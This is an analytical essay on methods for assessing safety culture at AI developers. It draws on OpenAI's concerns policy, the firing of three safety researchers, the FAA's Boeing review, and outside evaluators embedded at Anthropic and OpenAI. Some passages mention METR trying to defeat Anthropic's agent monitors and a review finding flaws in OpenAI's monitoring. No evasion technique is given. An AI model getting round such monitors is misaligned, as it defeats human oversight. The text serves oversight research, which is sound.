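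OpenAI's reply doesn't settle the matter, because in the quoted remarks its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, neither disputes the exchange nor offers another version of it. He said that the company takes safety concerns seriously and has internal channels for them, and that it had slowed some AI development and recognised "a need to move faster" on security.

Whether the exchange was typical is a separate question. Two employees told the newspaper that colleagues had raised similar concerns for months, and that each time executives brushed them aside or acted too slowly. This makes a pattern more likely, though people who contact a reporter after an attack have a particular reason to remember the warnings that failed. An assessor would need every written concern about testing from those months, including any that led to a fix. (The New York Times is also suing OpenAI over copyright, as the article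 discloses.)

The same report describes a warning from outside the company and what followed. In July, researchers at the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems. Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, wrote in a shared Slack channel that it was "pretty sad" they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Because a coder would have recorded the Slack message alone as ridicule and the payment alone as a healthy response, the codebook has a field for later events so that both are recorded.

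Another researcher, Patrick Wardle, said that his team's report of a serious flaw sat unaddressed in OpenAI's official programme until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly. OpenAI then fixed the flaw. Researchers without such contacts may have had to wait.

### What OpenAI's policy covers

OpenAI's procedure for internal warnings, the *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), is public. The policy, dated 12 January, forbids retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, including subtle forms such as deliberately isolating them.

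The policy treats reports of misconduct differently from AI safety concerns. When somebody reports possible misconduct, such as fraud or harassment, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two working days, assign an investigator and provide an update within 30 days. A safety concern goes to the Compliance team, which checks with experts whether the right people are making, or have made, the decision with enough information. OpenAI states in the policy that this is not a formal investigation.

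The distinction is defensible, because an investigator can establish whether someone falsified an invoice but is poorly placed to settle a research dispute about whether a model is dangerous. An intentional breach of OpenAI's AI safety policies also counts as misconduct, so the company could investigate it. But the policy lists non-compliance with the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's main safety framework, as an example of a safety concern. By contrast, Anthropic promised in its May 2025 framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, to "track and investigate" reported breaches.

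If the policy were applied to the emails about monitoring, the employees could escalate, and the reviewers could find that senior executives had understood the risk and decided to go ahead. The reviewers might still take the matter to a board committee, but the policy also allows them to conclude that the right people had made the decision. OpenAI would then have fully followed its procedure, and the monitoring could remain unchanged.

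The policy also protects staff who report to outside authorities, such as regulators, the police and Congress, without telling the company first. Independent research groups are not on that list. The policy gives unauthorised disclosure to third parties and the use of unapproved communication channels as examples of misconduct. Safety researchers who need to talk to outside experts must therefore know what the company has authorised.

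### Three dismissals

That question became public in October 2026, after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three had argued that developers should keep their models' written reasoning visible so that people can monitor it for misbehaviour. Korbak had also been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a nonprofit evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack.

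*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, describes a leak inquiry at OpenAI. On 1 September The Information, a news site, published a story about the design of OpenAI's latest model, and within weeks the company opened the inquiry. Its security staff called in three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had switched on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher whom METR had hired to help with its investigation. OpenAI fired all three a week later.

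In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking anything. They write that policies for the Hugging Face investigation were still developing while Korbak worked on it, and that he tried to follow them. They say board members and senior executives knew that Balesni was promoting an agreement between companies on monitoring, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. By their account, Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting and had asked the company to remove her access, but it had not done so. When she opened a sensitive email by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

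Korbak has said that he was told the reason for his firing only orally. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his post: "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." He believes that OpenAI fired him for raising concerns about monitoring. In a post quoted by CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, Balesni claims that the company fired the researchers for putting safety above its near-term interests.

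OpenAI rejects this. Its research leaders replied on 9 October in a note that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints in full. They say the three broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that the investigation found a breach of trust "beyond what’s outlined in the letter". They add that OpenAI has never fired anyone for raising concerns and is "extremely forgiving" of honest mistakes. A spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, that this was not the only reason for the dismissals, and that Wang's access to the email account was not itself a problem. The company's public statement was no more specific about why it fired them, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

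The disappearing messages make the facts harder to establish. The policy lists the use of unapproved channels as misconduct, so OpenAI may have had a rule to enforce. But Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" that is common in Silicon Valley, and people use them for privacy as well as to hide leaks. If no copies survive, neither side can use the chats to show whether the researchers disclosed a secret. A coder should record the messages as missing and not treat their deletion as evidence of what they contained.

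A codebook could class the dismissals as "enforcement of confidentiality", which covers why the company acted, or as "deterrent to speaking up", which covers the effect on everyone else. Coders should be able to assign both, with separate evidence for each, because a company can fire someone for a genuine leak and still frighten colleagues who never leaked anything.

To judge the motive, an assessor would need the investigation file, the written rules on METR and Signal that applied at the time, and the permissions the researchers had received. It would be especially informative to know how OpenAI treated the other people called into meetings. Suppose six of them had used Signal to talk to outsiders, three of those six had argued loudly for more outside scrutiny, and OpenAI fired exactly those three. A random choice of three from the six would produce that group one time in 20. That would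 look bad for the company, though people who argue for outside scrutiny may also talk to outsiders more and share more with them.

The assessor would judge the effect of the dismissals by comparing how often staff raised concerns and contacted outside evaluators before and after them, and by surveying staff anonymously. Korbak reports that former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns or contact outside evaluators. His report is a reason to investigate but weak evidence on its own, because he is a party to the dispute and frightened people might well confide in him first.

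Even so, the public record supports the code for deterrence better than it supports any conclusion about motive. OpenAI's staff know that the company fired three outspoken colleagues over sensitive information, but they apparently do not know what those colleagues did wrong. A cautious employee will therefore avoid much permitted conduct too. The company could publish precise rules on working with outside safety organisations, as the three researchers ask, which would reduce this effect without discussing anyone's case. Their account of Wang's email is also relevant to what Reason called a just culture. If OpenAI did punish a mistake that she reported within minutes, the next person to make one has less reason to report it, whatever the company's leaders write about forgiveness.

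The dismissals may also affect the texts available to later coders. Staff who have seen security officers inspect personal phones may put fewer worries in writing. OpenAI has paused training of its most advanced models, which would leave fewer new problems to write about. If the number of written concerns falls after October 2026, a coder will need other evidence to tell whether staff had fewer worries or had stopped writing them down.

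## On-site assessments that combine documents, interviews and surveys

An assessor working inside a company can ask staff about worries they no longer put in writing and check the answers against policies and records. The fullest example comes from aviation, where a panel spent a year examining Boeing. Outside evaluators first worked on site at AI developers in 2026, but they were there to test technical safeguards and investigate an incident, not to assess culture.

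### The panel on Boeing

After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in 2018 and 2019, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in 2020. Section 103 required an expert panel to review makers of large airliners that do certification work on behalf of the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). More than 1,000 people at Boeing do this work, which includes approving designs, so it matters whether they feel able to refuse their employer. The panel had to judge how far Boeing's procedures fostered a safety culture, and whether Boeing had instilled in these people "a commitment to safety above all other priorities".

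The panel worked from March 2023 to February 2024 and reported its results in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*. Boeing supplied more than 4,000 pages of documents, and one team analysed over 100 policies and procedures. A second team reviewed seven existing surveys by Boeing and two unions and sorted the answers into positive and negative. The panel also held more than 250 interviews, each at least an hour long, with staff of Boeing and the FAA, from line workers to a member of Boeing's board. It took its categories from James Reason's account of safety culture. Boeing had adopted the same categories, so the panel was partly assessing the company against its own standard.

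The panel made 27 findings and 53 recommendations. Several findings concern a gap between what Boeing had put in writing and what its employees knew or did:

| What Boeing had put in writing | What the panel found |
|---|---|
| Speak Up, a confidential online portal, is a preferred way to report concerns | Staff distrusted its anonymity and preferred to tell their managers |
| Safety culture has five parts: reporting, just, flexible, learning and informed | Most employees interviewed had no working grasp of just and reporting culture, and staff knew less about the other three |
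| A safety management system covers the whole company | Staff doubted that it would last, and the manuals left most of them unclear about their own part in it |
| Engineers who do certification work have new supervisors | Some had little or no contact with them and still reported to their old ones |
| Everyone should "Seek, Speak & Listen" | The panel saw attention to speaking, and little or none to seeking or listening |

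The finding about the five parts is weaker evidence than it looks, because the panel was mostly testing how well Boeing had explained its terms. A mechanic may admit a mistake because his foreman treats mistakes fairly, even if he has never heard the phrase "just culture". He may also hide a mistake despite being able to recite all five parts.

The finding about Boeing's Speak Up portal is better evidence because it concerns behaviour. The panel found that concerns taken to managers did not consistently reach the safety management system, and an analyst who counted only the portal's reports would have missed those concerns. Telling a manager can be a sign of trust, but some Boeing staff hesitated to report concerns because they feared retaliation, and a manager who decided an employee's pay might also have to investigate that employee's report.

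The panel also examined what Boeing measured and rewarded. Product safety accounted for about 4 per cent of the annual incentive award for 2022, although safety could also count in individual appraisals. Boeing tracked how many employees completed its safety training but not whether they had learned anything. The panel asked Boeing for data on whether its measures to protect the certifying staff were working, and Boeing supplied none. In August 2023 the company changed the wording of its policy from "we make safety our top priority" to "safety is our foundation". A change of wording proves little by itself, and the incentive formula is better evidence of the priorities Boeing acted on.

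A researcher who codes texts would object to parts of the method. The interview team wrote its criteria for judging the answers after the interviews, and the panel gives no figure for agreement between assessors. The panel's description of its method mentions no emails or chat messages, so the documents could show what Boeing told staff to do but seldom what they did under schedule pressure. Confidentiality agreements also kept proprietary material out of the report, so readers cannot check much of the documentary evidence.

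The FAA agreed with all 53 recommendations, 44 of them addressed to Boeing alone, according to its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). Boeing wrote in its *2024 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2024) that its work on the safety management system and on speaking up would help it address the findings.

### The regulator's surveys of itself

In late 2019 the FAA surveyed the roughly 7,000 staff of its Aviation Safety office about safety culture, and about a quarter replied. The results leaked the next year. Nearly half of the respondents disagreed that the FAA made data-driven safety decisions regardless of outside pressure, according to press accounts summarised in the National Academies' *Safety Culture and Its Assessment* (2022). One employee compared meetings with industry to turning up at a knife fight with toy weapons. Congress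 then passed a law, reproduced in the same report, requiring the FAA to assess the office's safety culture every year through fiscal year 2031 and to survey all its staff.

For the first of these assessments, in 2022, a contractor used a general questionnaire about organisational culture, with a few added questions on safety. Thirty per cent of staff replied, and the results suggested a more passive and defensive workplace than senior managers wanted. The National Academies' second report on aviation hazards (2024) points out that drawing conclusions about safety culture from such a questionnaire takes "a considerable inferential leap". Some staff also could not see how the questions related to their work.

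In 2023 the FAA switched to a survey of more than 80 questions, based mainly on ten safety culture traits from the IAEA. Each person answered 20 questions, chosen at random, which took less than eight minutes on average. This time 37 per cent replied. FAA officials said that about 40 per cent is normal for surveys of federal employees, but the NRC gets 70 per cent or more.

The officials reported that staff now felt free to speak up without fear of retribution. That may be true, but frightened staff may be the least likely to reply to a survey. If 80 per cent of respondents felt free to speak, the share among all staff could be anywhere from 30 to 93 per cent, depending on how the others felt. The respondents had about the same mix of managers and front-line staff as the whole office, but they may still have felt safer than those who didn't reply.

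The National Academies' committee supported the new questions but criticised the wider assessment. It regarded a survey as only the first step in a conversation between managers and staff, and it had no evidence that the most senior managers were taking part in such a conversation. It also judged an annual survey too frequent to pick up changes in a large organisation's culture. The committee would rather the FAA spent some years running focus groups and telling staff what it had learned from them and what it was changing.

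### Evaluators inside AI developers

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "embedded assessment" for a review in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. It describes two early examples. In March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's AI agents. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent six days on site at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. The two organisations could not query the model involved or directly access relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to leave a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

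METR and Redwood also ran a pilot review at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, apparently separate from the incident investigation. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. The researchers had an escort on site and used devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted.

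Such visits can still produce some incidental evidence about culture. For example, an evaluator who reports a flaw sees whether the team admits it, argues or goes quiet. But an evaluator who spends three weeks with one system's team cannot tell whether that team is typical of the company.

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's work remotely. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew partly on five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's risk report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. A company has time to word such answers carefully, so they are better evidence of its official position than of its habits.

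In September 2026 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

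On 15 October Anthropic announced more generous terms for METR. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can challenge publicly without revealing the redacted content. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish.

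### What an assessor of culture would need

METR's new access goes well beyond the earlier arrangements, but it would probably not be enough for a study of Anthropic's culture. Researchers would need searchable messages, protected interviews, freedom to choose their sample and the right to publish.

Charnock and colleagues list messaging channels with interviews and meetings as ways to reach staff, rather than as an archive to search. The documents they name are assessment results, agent logs and incident reports. They recommend giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar work. This makes sense for testing safeguards, but an ordinary employee cannot open an executive's mailbox. An evaluator with that access at OpenAI might therefore never have seen the emails in which two employees warned executives about monitoring.

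Excluding legally privileged information could also limit an assessment of culture more than an assessment of software, because a company whose managers send unwelcome findings through the legal department might withhold the messages that contain them. An independent lawyer could check a sample of what the company withholds.

Staff will speak more freely if nobody from the company is listening. *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* (UA.News) cites a TechCrunch report that Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues. The day before that access was announced, METR had asked developers to allow private staff interviews. Reuters reports that developers and evaluators are discussing whether to have company employees observe embedded teams as they work. An observer might protect trade secrets during a technical test, but would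 defeat the purpose of an interview about whether managers punish dissent. Interviewers should also keep names out of their notes, because a court could later order the company or the evaluator to hand over the notes.

To choose a fair sample, the assessor needs complete lists of staff, launches and channels, and must draw from them without the company's help. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors should set their own criteria and adjust the scope as issues emerge. They also want auditors to have access to governance records, staff interviews and data on how computing power is allocated. The data on computing power could settle Jan Leike's complaint about OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues add that a developer should grant any further request for information unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should give to the evaluator. A culture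 assessor could record those refusals as evidence.

Letting assessors choose their own sample gives less assurance if the company has picked a friendly assessor. At present Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose mandatory disclosure of financial ties, and standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. Developers and evaluators have also discussed a rule against evaluators working inside two AI companies at once, which would protect secrets but make it harder for one team to compare several companies.

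Charnock and colleagues want detailed public reports at least every quarter, with evaluators controlling the text and free to say whether a redaction affects the conclusions. Quarterly reports would suit a study of individual warnings and replies, but would be too frequent for a score meant to describe a whole culture. Brundage and colleagues, like the National Academies' committee, treat safety culture as slow to change and recommend periodic in-depth assessments.

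The two groups disagree more seriously about who should run the assessment. Brundage and colleagues insist on independence, because self-assessment has a poor record in other industries. The National Academies recommend that the organisation keep ownership of the process even if it brings in specialists, since employees may otherwise conclude that management isn't serious. Both positions are reasonable because they serve different purposes. A company that wants to improve has to act on the results itself, but outsiders deciding whether to trust the company should not rely on an assessment it controls.

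### When policy, messages and survey disagree

The National Academies recommend combining methods because each has weaknesses. A researcher who lives among staff for a long time, as an anthropologist would, has the best chance of uncovering deep assumptions, but the work is slow, expensive and hard to repeat. Observing people at work and analysing documents is quicker but less likely to uncover these assumptions. Surveys are cheap but shallow, and the focus groups that help to interpret them may not be representative. Checking a finding against sources with different weaknesses is called triangulation.

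In a hypothetical case, an AI company's policy allows any engineer to halt a launch over a safety concern. The company runs an anonymous survey, as the EU's Code of Practice suggests, and 400 of its 1,000 staff reply. Of these, 340 (85 per cent) say they are comfortable raising concerns. The messages sent before the last ten launches contain 50 safety concerns. Managers put off 35 of them until after the launch, and no engineer used the right to halt a launch.

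Averaging these results and calling the culture fairly good would hide the difference between them. The survey covered whether staff could raise concerns, and the messages record what happened when they did. Both can be accurate if staff speak freely and managers take little notice.

The next step is to break the survey down by team. If only 12 of the 30 respondents who test models feel comfortable, compared with 328 of the other 370, the company's average would hide the answers of the people whose warnings matter most.

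The assessor could show the testers particular message threads and ask why nobody halted the launch in March. One tester might say she never knew she was allowed to. Another might say the last person who tried lost his bonus. The messages would look the same in both cases, but the first calls for better training and the second for a change in how managers treat dissent.

Sources can also agree because the same people shaped them. If the same lawyers drafted the policy, briefed the interviewees and taught staff what not to put in an email, three favourable sources may provide little more evidence than one.

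Triangulation also takes a lot of work. At the speed Miller and colleagues estimate for hand coding, coding as many pages as Boeing supplied would take about 330 to 1,000 hours, not including interviews. According to the National Academies (2024), the FAA concluded that assessing each company with a full set of methods would take too many resources for routine oversight. It chose instead to prompt its inspectors to record concerns about behaviour related to safety culture.

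### Staff who know that someone is reading

An assessor's presence can change the evidence. In the FAA's report on Boeing, the panel notes that some interviewees mentioned being briefed by Boeing's legal department before their interviews. Some panel members also thought that employees saw the review as an audit, and interviewees asked few questions. The lawyers may only have explained people's rights, and the panel does not say whether the briefing changed anyone's answers. This evidence is weak and comes from interviews, but people who know that an outsider may read their messages have at least as much reason to be careful.

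Some staff may phone colleagues instead of writing to them, especially at OpenAI since it dismissed the three researchers, and this makes a company look calmer than it is. Others may write more than before so that their objections are on record when the assessor arrives, which makes the company look more troubled than it is.

The simplest way to guard against staff changing what they write is to rely on messages from before they knew about the assessment. The assessor can also code messages from an equally long period afterwards and compare the two. If written safety concerns fall from, say, 100 to 60 while routine bug reports stay level and replies such as "call me" become more common, staff have probably moved some of their worries out of writing. If concerns and bug reports fall together, a quieter period at work is a more likely explanation.

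This comparison becomes harder with permanent evaluators. Amodei has committed Anthropic to an ongoing arrangement, so staff writing messages since the October announcement could know that METR was there. They may stop thinking about it after a few months. An assessor could look for signs of this, such as jokes and blunt remarks that disappear in October and return by spring.

Being observed may also improve how a company handles safety. If a manager answers an engineer's concern properly because METR might read the reply, the engineer still benefits. To find out whether managers keep doing this when they aren't observed, an assessor could return after a year and read what they wrote in the meantime.

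## What limits a verdict on a single organisation

Even after coding a company's messages, interviewing its staff and returning a year later, an assessor has evidence about only one company. To conclude that it has a poor safety culture, the assessor needs to know how often its managers mishandle concerns, whether that rate is high by a reasonable standard, and whether it holds across the whole company. An assessor relying on one organisation's texts could be wrong about any of these, though most of the errors can be at least partly remedied.

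### Twenty leaked dismissals

Suppose two AI companies each have 100,000 written exchanges about safety concerns. Managers dismiss 2 per cent of the concerns (2,000) at the first company and 10 per cent (10,000) at the second. An employee at each company picks out 20 dismissals and sends them to a journalist. The two sets look identical, because both companies have more than enough dismissals to supply 20. Each leak shows that managers dismissed at least 20 concerns, or 0.02 per cent of the total, but the true rate remains unknown.

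Twenty exchanges drawn at random would be more informative. They would include at least one dismissal about 33 per cent of the time at the first company and 88 per cent at the second. A random sample of 300 would contain, on average, about 6 dismissals at the first company and 30 at the second, a difference that chance would hardly ever hide.

One leaked set might be more shocking than the other. If one dismissal in 1,000 is appalling, the first company has about 2 appalling dismissals and the second about 10, so the second employee has more to choose from. But a company with 500,000 exchanges and a dismissal rate of 2 per cent would also have about 10, so the worst messages partly reflect a company's size.

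The best remedy for selection bias is a random sample from the full archive. Outsiders who have only a leak can ask the leaker for a complete slice of the archive, such as every message in one channel during the fortnight before a launch. The leaker still chooses the channel and the fortnight, but not the individual messages. It also helps to ask how the leaker collected the messages, because searching for a hated manager's name produces a different collection from saving whatever arrived.

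### The missing scale

Suppose the assessor gets the random sample and finds 30 dismissals in 300 exchanges. The rate is 10 per cent, with a 95 per cent margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 300), or about 3.4 percentage points. The assessor knows the rate fairly well but cannot tell whether 10 per cent is high.

Access to only one company may limit how well an assessor can judge its safety culture. Guldenmund argues that people can see their own culture only by comparing it with a contrasting one. Reader and colleagues suspect that unobtrusive indicators may be most useful for benchmarking large samples of organisations.

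The easiest comparison is with the same company at another time, but it needs more data than people expect. If the rate falls from 10 per cent to 7 per cent in next year's sample of 300, the 3-point fall is within its margin of error of about 4.5 points. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real fall of that size, the assessor would need about 1,350 exchanges from each year. Coders should also read the exchanges from both years in mixed order, with the dates removed, so that a gradual change in how they apply the codes doesn't look like a change in the company.

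Comparing teams avoids some of these problems, but teams receive different concerns. A security team mostly hears about flaws that someone can demonstrate, while a research team may hear that a future model could deceive its testers. The same difficulty affects comparisons with other industries. A nurse who reports a wrong dose describes a known hazard with an accepted remedy, so a hospital manager has less excuse to dismiss the report than a research manager has to dismiss a speculative worry. Companies in different industries are easier to compare on simpler matters, such as how long people wait for an answer and whether they learn the outcome.

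The assessor may find a better benchmark inside the company by coding how the same managers treat warnings about lost customers or revenue. Dismissing 10 per cent of safety concerns is a bad sign if they dismiss only 2 per cent of commercial ones, but if they dismiss 25 per cent of commercial ones, they may simply be overworked or rude. The comparison is fair only between warnings with similarly strong evidence, because a fall in sales is easier to document than a risk that nobody has yet seen.

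### Why national scores don't describe a firm

An assessor who lacks a scale and uses Hofstede's national scores instead would repeat the ecological fallacy, because what is true of a group may not be true of its members or of smaller groups within it. For example, a country's high score for uncertainty avoidance does not show that engineers there will be cautious about launches. McSweeney (2013) illustrates the fallacy with a hung jury, which is indecisive as a group because its individual members are very decisive.

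The standard statistical example comes from a 1950 paper by the sociologist William Robinson on illiteracy and immigration in the United States. McSweeney reports that immigrants were slightly more likely to be illiterate (a correlation of 0.12 among individuals), but states with more immigrants had less illiteracy (a correlation of −0.53). The state correlation was negative because immigrants had tended to settle where more of the native population could read.

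Hofstede's dimensions have the same problem. He measured uncertainty avoidance with questions about following rules, staying with an employer and feeling stressed. In *Critical Issues in the Hofstede and GLOBE National Culture Models*, Venaik and Brewer report that answers to the three questions correlate across countries at 0.58, 0.46 and 0.44, but across individuals at only 0.14, 0.00 and −0.11. A person who likes rules is therefore hardly more likely to want a stable job, and an individual score for uncertainty avoidance would mean little because it would add up nearly unrelated answers.

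They show how this can happen with an invented country of 15 people. Five people score high on the question about rules, five others on job stability and the remaining five on stress, and the country averages 4 on each question. A second country has six high scorers on each question and averages 4.2 on each. The three averages rise together from one country to the next, although the answers are negatively correlated within each country.

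Marieke de Mooij defends a looser use of the scores. She thinks it is fine to say that a country with a high score has more rule-followers, more people who want stable jobs and more stressed people, provided nobody assumes that they are the same people. Venaik and Brewer reply with another invented country, which has an overall score of 4.07 but only four people who score high on rules. It has a higher score than the first country but fewer rule-followers, so even de Mooij's cautious statement can be false.

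The evidence for organisations comes from GLOBE, a later study that measured nine dimensions of culture in both nations and organisations. Of its nine scales for practices, seven were reliable for nations but only two for organisations. None of its nine scales for values was reliable for organisations. Scales with the same name may also measure different things. Hofstede and GLOBE both have a dimension called uncertainty avoidance, but their scores correlate at −0.69 across 50 countries, so countries that score high on one tend to score low on the other.

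These results also weaken the case for using national scores to judge the tone of a message. To tell whether a mild query is a serious objection, a coder should look at how the same writer objects to other things, such as a bad budget or a late delivery.

### National dimensions inside a French company

In *From tool to colleague*, Le Van and Curcio applied Hofstede's dimensions inside one French software company. The company had 302 developers in France, Morocco and Romania who could use its new in-house language models, and Le Van and Curcio interviewed 17 of them about AI tools. Studying one employer was sensible because differences between employers could not explain differences between the countries.

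They asked each developer one question per dimension. For power distance they asked "Who was at the origin of your LLM usage?", and for uncertainty avoidance they asked how the developer perceived the risks of working with a language model. They then scored each developer from low to high and compared the results with the official national scores. But Hofstede's questions about rules, jobs and stress measure something different from an opinion about ChatGPT, so a developer's score and a country's score are not the same quantity even when both use a 0 to 100 scale.

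Individual scores vary a lot within countries. The six Moroccan developers range from low to high on power distance. The paper describes them as medium-high on average, but it illustrates this with a remark about passing information to one's manager, made by the one developer it scores as low. Five of the six French developers score high on uncertainty avoidance, and the sixth scores between low and medium.

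All 17 developers in Le Van and Curcio's study already used AI tools at least once a week, so there was no difference in adoption for national culture to explain. Their conclusion that culture is not a primary driver of AI adoption may well be true, but their data cannot show it. The Moroccan developers did report deeper changes in how they saw themselves as professionals, but most of them were also less experienced than most of the French developers, which could also explain the difference.

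An AI developer with offices in several countries could avoid the problems with national scores by measuring what it wants to know at each office. If staff in London and Tokyo raise similar concerns and get different replies, the assessor has found a difference between the offices and doesn't need a national score to support it.

### Two teams and one average

A company can divide along lines other than its offices. Guldenmund reports Joanne Martin's distinction between three views of organisational culture. On the integration view, an organisation has one substantial culture. On the differentiation view, it has several subcultures. On the fragmentation view, people continually make sense of events, and any agreement is temporary.

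A company-wide average can hide differences between teams as easily in messages as in a survey. Suppose that, of 300 sampled concerns, the safety team was responsible for answering 200 and dismissed 3, while product managers were responsible for answering 100 and dismissed 27. The company's dismissal rate is 10 per cent, but the safety team's is 1.5 per cent and the product managers' is 27 per cent, so the average describes neither group.

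The average can also improve when neither team dismisses a smaller share of the concerns it receives. If the safety team grows and answers 240 of next year's 300 concerns, and both teams dismiss the same share as before, total dismissals fall to about 20 and the company's rate to under 7 per cent. A board that saw only this figure might wrongly conclude that the product managers were dismissing a smaller share of concerns.

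The best remedy is to sample enough exchanges from each team to calculate a separate rate for it, and to treat concerns raised between teams as their own group. A tester's warning to a product manager is a stronger test of the company's priorities than a discussion between two testers who already agree. Assessors should also try groupings that do not appear on the organisation chart. For example, the important divide may be between people who joined before a large investment and those who joined after it, which a comparison of teams would miss.

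### What people delete, withhold or avoid writing

Random sampling can't recover a message that nobody wrote or kept. American courts have documented this problem at Google, where internal chats were deleted after 24 hours unless someone had turned history on. In Epic Games' antitrust case, Judge James Donato found in 2023 that Google had let employees decide which chats to keep, despite its legal duty to preserve the relevant ones. In the government's case about Google's search business, Judge Amit Mehta in 2024 criticised how far the company went to avoid creating a paper trail, though he did not impose sanctions. Both cases were about competition, but an engineer who learns to avoid writing about market share can do the same with a safety problem.

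Companies can also withhold messages that still exist. Authors and news publishers suing OpenAI for copyright infringement wanted to know why it had deleted data from Library Genesis (LibGen), a pirate library. OpenAI claimed that a group of Slack messages about the deletion were legally privileged and withheld them all. According to the court order quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI loses yet another discovery motion* (2025), most of the messages were "plainly devoid of any request for legal advice". A lawyer's only contribution was to rename the channel from "excise-libgen" to "project-clear".

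The judge, Ona Wang, rejected OpenAI's claims for most of the disputed documents, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025) reports. In November 2025 she also ordered the company to hand over its in-house lawyers' communications about the reasons for the deletion. Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) explains that the court did not allow OpenAI to rely on its own good faith, as it had done, while blocking evidence about its state of mind. OpenAI disagreed with the ruling and said it intended to appeal, according to the New York Daily News (2025).

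The new channel name doesn't prove anyone's motive, and choosing a neutral name may have been ordinary caution. Whatever the motive, a coder who searched channel names for "libgen" would have missed the discussion, and a coder who accepted the company's label would have classified ordinary staff talk as legal advice.

To work out how much missing messages could matter, an assessor can ask the company for its retention settings and a list of everything it withholds, with dates, participants and general subjects. Suppose the company withholds 30 of the 300 sampled exchanges, and coders find 27 dismissals among the other 270. The dismissal rate for the full sample is 9 per cent if none of the withheld exchanges is a dismissal, and 19 per cent if all of them are. Publishing both figures gives the company a reason to release more.

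To assess spoken exchanges, the assessor can start from events that should have left a record, such as a launch that went ahead after a failed test. If there is no written discussion of the failure, the assessor should interview the people involved separately. If they settled the matter properly in a meeting, each of them should be able to say what reason persuaded the others.

### What the coder expects to find

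Even a complete archive contains many ambiguous messages. "We've been over this" could be a brush-off or a fair reminder of a long discussion last week. Coders will tend to choose the reading that fits their existing opinion of the company, so one who has read that it is reckless will tend to see a brush-off.

A verdict on an organisation's culture may depend on who reaches it, even when that person is an experienced researcher. Schein's book contrasts two companies, which it calls Action and Multi, and Guldenmund says a reader can't avoid the impression that Schein prefers Action. Guldenmund also asks whether another researcher would have produced a different theory of an organisation's culture, or whether the theory depends on the particular pairing of researcher and organisation. He thinks Schein treats his own conclusions as quite definite.

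Expectations can also lead researchers to explain away evidence against a theory. Le Van and Curcio counted the French developers' resemblance to Hofstede's profile of France as consistent with the national scores, but when the Romanian developers differed from the profile of Romania, they suggested that the profession or the company might be responsible. Both explanations are plausible, but if researchers can use either one, hardly any result could count against the national profiles.

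Fixing the codes in advance limits this freedom, as long as the assessor also states which results would count against the hypothesis. Concealing the company's name also helps, as it would with Enron's emails. After the coding is finished, the assessor can ask the coders to guess the company and check whether those who guessed correctly coded more harshly.

An assessor can also measure the effect of reputation directly by giving the same 60 ambiguous threads to two groups of coders, telling one group that the company has won a safety award and the other that it is under investigation. The coders should learn of the deception afterwards. If the groups find 15 and 27 dismissals on average, reputation alone can shift the count by 12, and the assessor should not rely on smaller differences in similar threads.

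A colleague who did none of the coding should also look for contrary cases. Suppose the draft report claims that product managers dismiss concerns when a launch is close, and the colleague finds five launches that managers delayed, all after warnings about hackers. The claim then has to be narrowed, because these managers do delay launches for security flaws, though perhaps not for the risk that customers will misuse the model.

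### What a single case can show

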